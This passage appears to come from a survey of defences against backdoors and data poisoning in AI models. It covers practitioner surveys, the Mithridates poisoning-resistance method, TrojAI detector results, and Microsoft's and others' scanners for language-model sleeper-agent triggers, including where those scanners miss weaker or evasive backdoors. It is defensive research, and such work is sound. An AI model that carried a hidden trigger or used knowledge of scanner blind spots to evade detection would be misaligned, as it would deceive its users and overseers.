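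Respondents to the survey reported only the access they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher. They came mostly from Europe and North America, and 70 of them left some questions unanswered. The survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and it ended before coding agents came into wide use. It is therefore a poor guide to companies that now build products on somebody else's language model.

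Knowing about AI security did not seem to make respondents more careful. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between that knowledge and how much access outsiders had to the data or the model.

### Malicious files and trained-in backdoors

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor trained into a model harming anyone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in *Mithridates* (2023) that no backdoor attack on a production model was publicly known. The attacks on coding agents in 2026, including Microsoft's Lazarus, were demonstrations by researchers and security companies.

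Attackers use AI tools and model files to spread ordinary malware, which Microsoft distinguishes from model poisoning. A model download can contain a program that runs as soon as the user loads the model. The program doesn't need a trigger or a neural network, and a conventional malware scanner may find it. A backdoor in the weights contains no such program, so the scanner won't detect it.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 news story about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that could run code on a user's computer. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an extension that used the name of Anthropic's coding agent and gave the attacker lasting remote access to the victim's computer. "Backdoor" in the second title has its older meaning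 of a secret way into a computer, and the incident is not evidence that anyone had tampered with a model.

Reports of "poisoning" can also be misleading. Grosse and colleagues mention that their earlier research found cases of poisoning in practice, but those cases may not have involved a trigger.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. If a trigger makes a model misread one image, the victim will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and can't reproduce it without knowing the trigger. But criminals may have little reason to use backdoors, because someone who can persuade a developer to install a malicious extension can take over the computer immediately, without training a model and waiting for somebody to use it.

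### What each role can check

The available checks depend mainly on what a person has in hand.

| Role | What they can examine | Main checks | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who trains a model | Data, training code and weights | Control data sources, verify files, inspect labels, measure resistance to poisoning | Poisoned examples that look normal |
| User who downloads a model | Weights and model files | Verify the model's origin, scan it, limit what it may do | Usually the training data |
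| User of a hosted model | Inputs and outputs | Test and monitor outputs, limit what the model may do | The data, the weights and any changes the provider makes |

A developer can limit how much data any one contributor supplies. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov recommend such quotas because they force an attacker to create and maintain many accounts, which costs more and is harder to hide. They also suggest adding data from trusted sources, which lowers the share an attacker could control.

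The next step is to check that files have not changed, using cryptographic hashes, as both Carlini and colleagues and NIST's taxonomy of attacks recommend. If poisoned data still gets through, the taxonomy lists defences such as cleaning the training set, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the finished model.

Developers can also check labels with an independent image network, which worked well against most of the false labels in FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. But a poisoned image with a correct label from an apparently honest contributor can pass all of these checks, so it helps to know how many poisoned examples a training pipeline can accept before the model learns a backdoor.

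### Measuring a pipeline's resistance

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's Mithridates is a method for measuring this number and increasing it. The developer poisons copies of the training data and sees how the model responds.

The developer doesn't know which trigger an attacker would choose, so Mithridates uses one that is very easy to learn, a random pattern covering 5% of the input. Most real triggers are smaller or fainter and should need more poisoned examples. An attacker could use a larger pattern but would gain little from it, because an adversarial patch of that size can fool a model that has no backdoor.

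The method has four steps:

1. Find training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that give high accuracy on the real task.
2. Train models at increasing poison rates and find the rate at which the test trigger reaches about half of its maximum success. This is the resistance point.
3. Poison the data at twice that rate and search for settings that keep accuracy high but stop the model from learning the trigger.
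4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

In the third step, the developer can combine the two aims into one score:

score = α · (accuracy on the real task) − (1 − α) · (success rate of the test trigger)

The weight α reflects how much accuracy the developer is willing to lose. A developer who would give up 3 percentage points of accuracy to cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to zero should set α to 100/103, or about 0.97.

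The table shows the results on four image datasets and one text dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Resistance point before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% / 90.5% | 0.035% / 0.120% | 3.4 times |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% / 91.4% | 0.031% / 0.121% | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% / 86.5% | 0.006% / 0.032% | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet | 57.9% / 54.6% | 0.004% / 0.010% | 2.5 times |
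| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 70.2% / 68.9% | 0.402% / 1.566% | 3.9 times |

For CIFAR-10, the resistance point rose from 3 images to 16. The new settings also helped against more realistic attacks. A strengthened version of Narcissus, the clean-label attack, needed 33 images instead of 9, and a single-pixel trigger needed about 294 instead of 97.

An attacker who can add nine images to a dataset can probably add 33, so this makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Greater resistance reduces accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered it by 42.

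Settings that stop a model from learning a few poisoned examples can also stop it from learning a few unusual but genuine ones, and so reduce its accuracy on rare classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, the settings more resistant to poisoning reduced accuracy on the remaining cats.

The resistance point is a useful warning, but some attacks may succeed with less poisoned data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude attackers who design the trigger with advance knowledge of the model. Feng and colleagues later optimised a trigger on a surrogate model and needed only five CIFAR-10 images, close to the three that the test trigger needed under ordinary settings. Nobody has reported how that attack performs against a pipeline tuned with Mithridates.

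The whole procedure took roughly 500 training runs per dataset. Each CIFAR-10 run took eight to ten minutes, for a total of about 75 hours of GPU time, which many developers could manage. Repeating the procedure for a large language model would take far too much compute, but a developer could use it when fine-tuning a small one.

### Checking where a downloaded model came from

A user who downloads a model can't repeat its training, but can start by checking that the file is the one the original developer released. A matching hash confirms this if the hash comes from a source the user trusts. If someone has fine-tuned the model since its release, the user can compare its weights with those of the original. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and again after every update.

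AI agents can help find suspicious edits to a model, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). But comparing a model with the original can't reveal a backdoor that the original already had, for instance because its developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned text. Finding that kind of backdoor requires examining the model itself.

Ordinary buyers can't use many detectors, because buyers usually lack the training data and sometimes the weights. Popovic and colleagues named only two earlier detectors that work under the same restrictions as DeBackdoor, and both are designed mainly to find patches.

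### What TrojAI found

The largest test of model scanners was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It started in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. NIST trained large numbers of clean and backdoored models, including image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. Competing teams submitted detectors without seeing the models in the final tests.

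The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and needs no inputs, but works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion, used by Neural Cleanse, searches for an input pattern that reliably changes the model's output. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew larger.

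Reese and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams had an AUC of 1.

Every backdoor in that round had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. The evaluators then ran the same four detectors on 12 language models whose backdoors had lower success rates. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the AUC fell to about 0.5. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop matters because an attacker may accept a weaker backdoor, which can take fewer poisoned examples and still succeed against an agent that encounters the trigger often.

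Weaker backdoors were not always much harder to detect. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05 when the evaluators switched to weaker backdoors. The details of the attack can matter as much as its strength. The evaluators also tested linear probes, simple classifiers that detect backdoor behaviour from a model's latent representations. The probes' average best AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

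False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models often learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can wrongly flag these as planted triggers. The difference may not matter much to a user, since an attacker could exploit either, but the risk of a false alarm makes it hard to accuse a supplier of tampering.

The detectors also tended to overfit. Many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect model, and a method developed for images usually needed a lot of work to handle text. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one. A single scanner is therefore likely to do worse on an unfamiliar model than its published score suggests.

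The programme did not test audio models, agents built on language models, or language models with more than about seven billion parameters. It also did not solve the problem of removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can weaken a backdoor, but that defenders can't be certain they have eliminated it.

### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images. A program can improve a patch by changing its pixels slightly, but it can only change text by swapping whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 27 trillion possible three-token triggers. Some scanners therefore try to reconstruct the attacker's output instead. Given the first few tokens of a fixed malicious response it has learned, a model tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest, even without the trigger.

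*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a scanner built for Microsoft. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce the poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model to output this memorised text, extracts phrases that might be triggers, and tests how the model responds to each one.

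A scanner can recognize a real trigger by two signs. The model's output becomes much more predictable, because the trigger produces a fixed response. The model's attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token, also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

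*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

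The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and has not been tried on models that handle images as well as text.

Other methods have also struggled with realistic cases. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor makes the model do and wants to find out what triggers it. They looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

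A scanner can sometimes give a useful hint about a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to work out the actual trigger.

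The benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests these methods against several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. A flag may be enough for a user who can switch to another model, but a developer who has spent months adapting the suspect model would want stronger evidence before discarding it.

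### Limiting the damage

Since scanners miss some backdoors, users also need protection that works when one is triggered. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends granting agents only the permissions the task requires, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting their network connections and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. If a backdoor makes an agent download a program from an attacker's server, a network rule that blocks unknown servers stops the download, whatever the trigger was.

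These limits don't help when the harmful output looks like normal work. A coding assistant can write a subtle security flaw, and a face recogniser can admit the wrong person, without exceeding its permissions. In such cases the user needs a second check that doesn't depend on the same model, such as a code review or an access card.

Users of hosted models depend most on such measures. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so these users can't run it. DeBackdoor can work remotely, but it is designed for classifiers. No search of this kind can find the signature-based backdoors described earlier. The provider can also replace the model at any time, so earlier test results may not apply to the current version.

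A customer can still ask the provider where the model and its data came from, test each new version on their own tasks and keep records of unusual outputs. NIST's taxonomy advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and to design the surrounding system so that attacker-controlled outputs do limited harm. A customer can do both without access to the weights.
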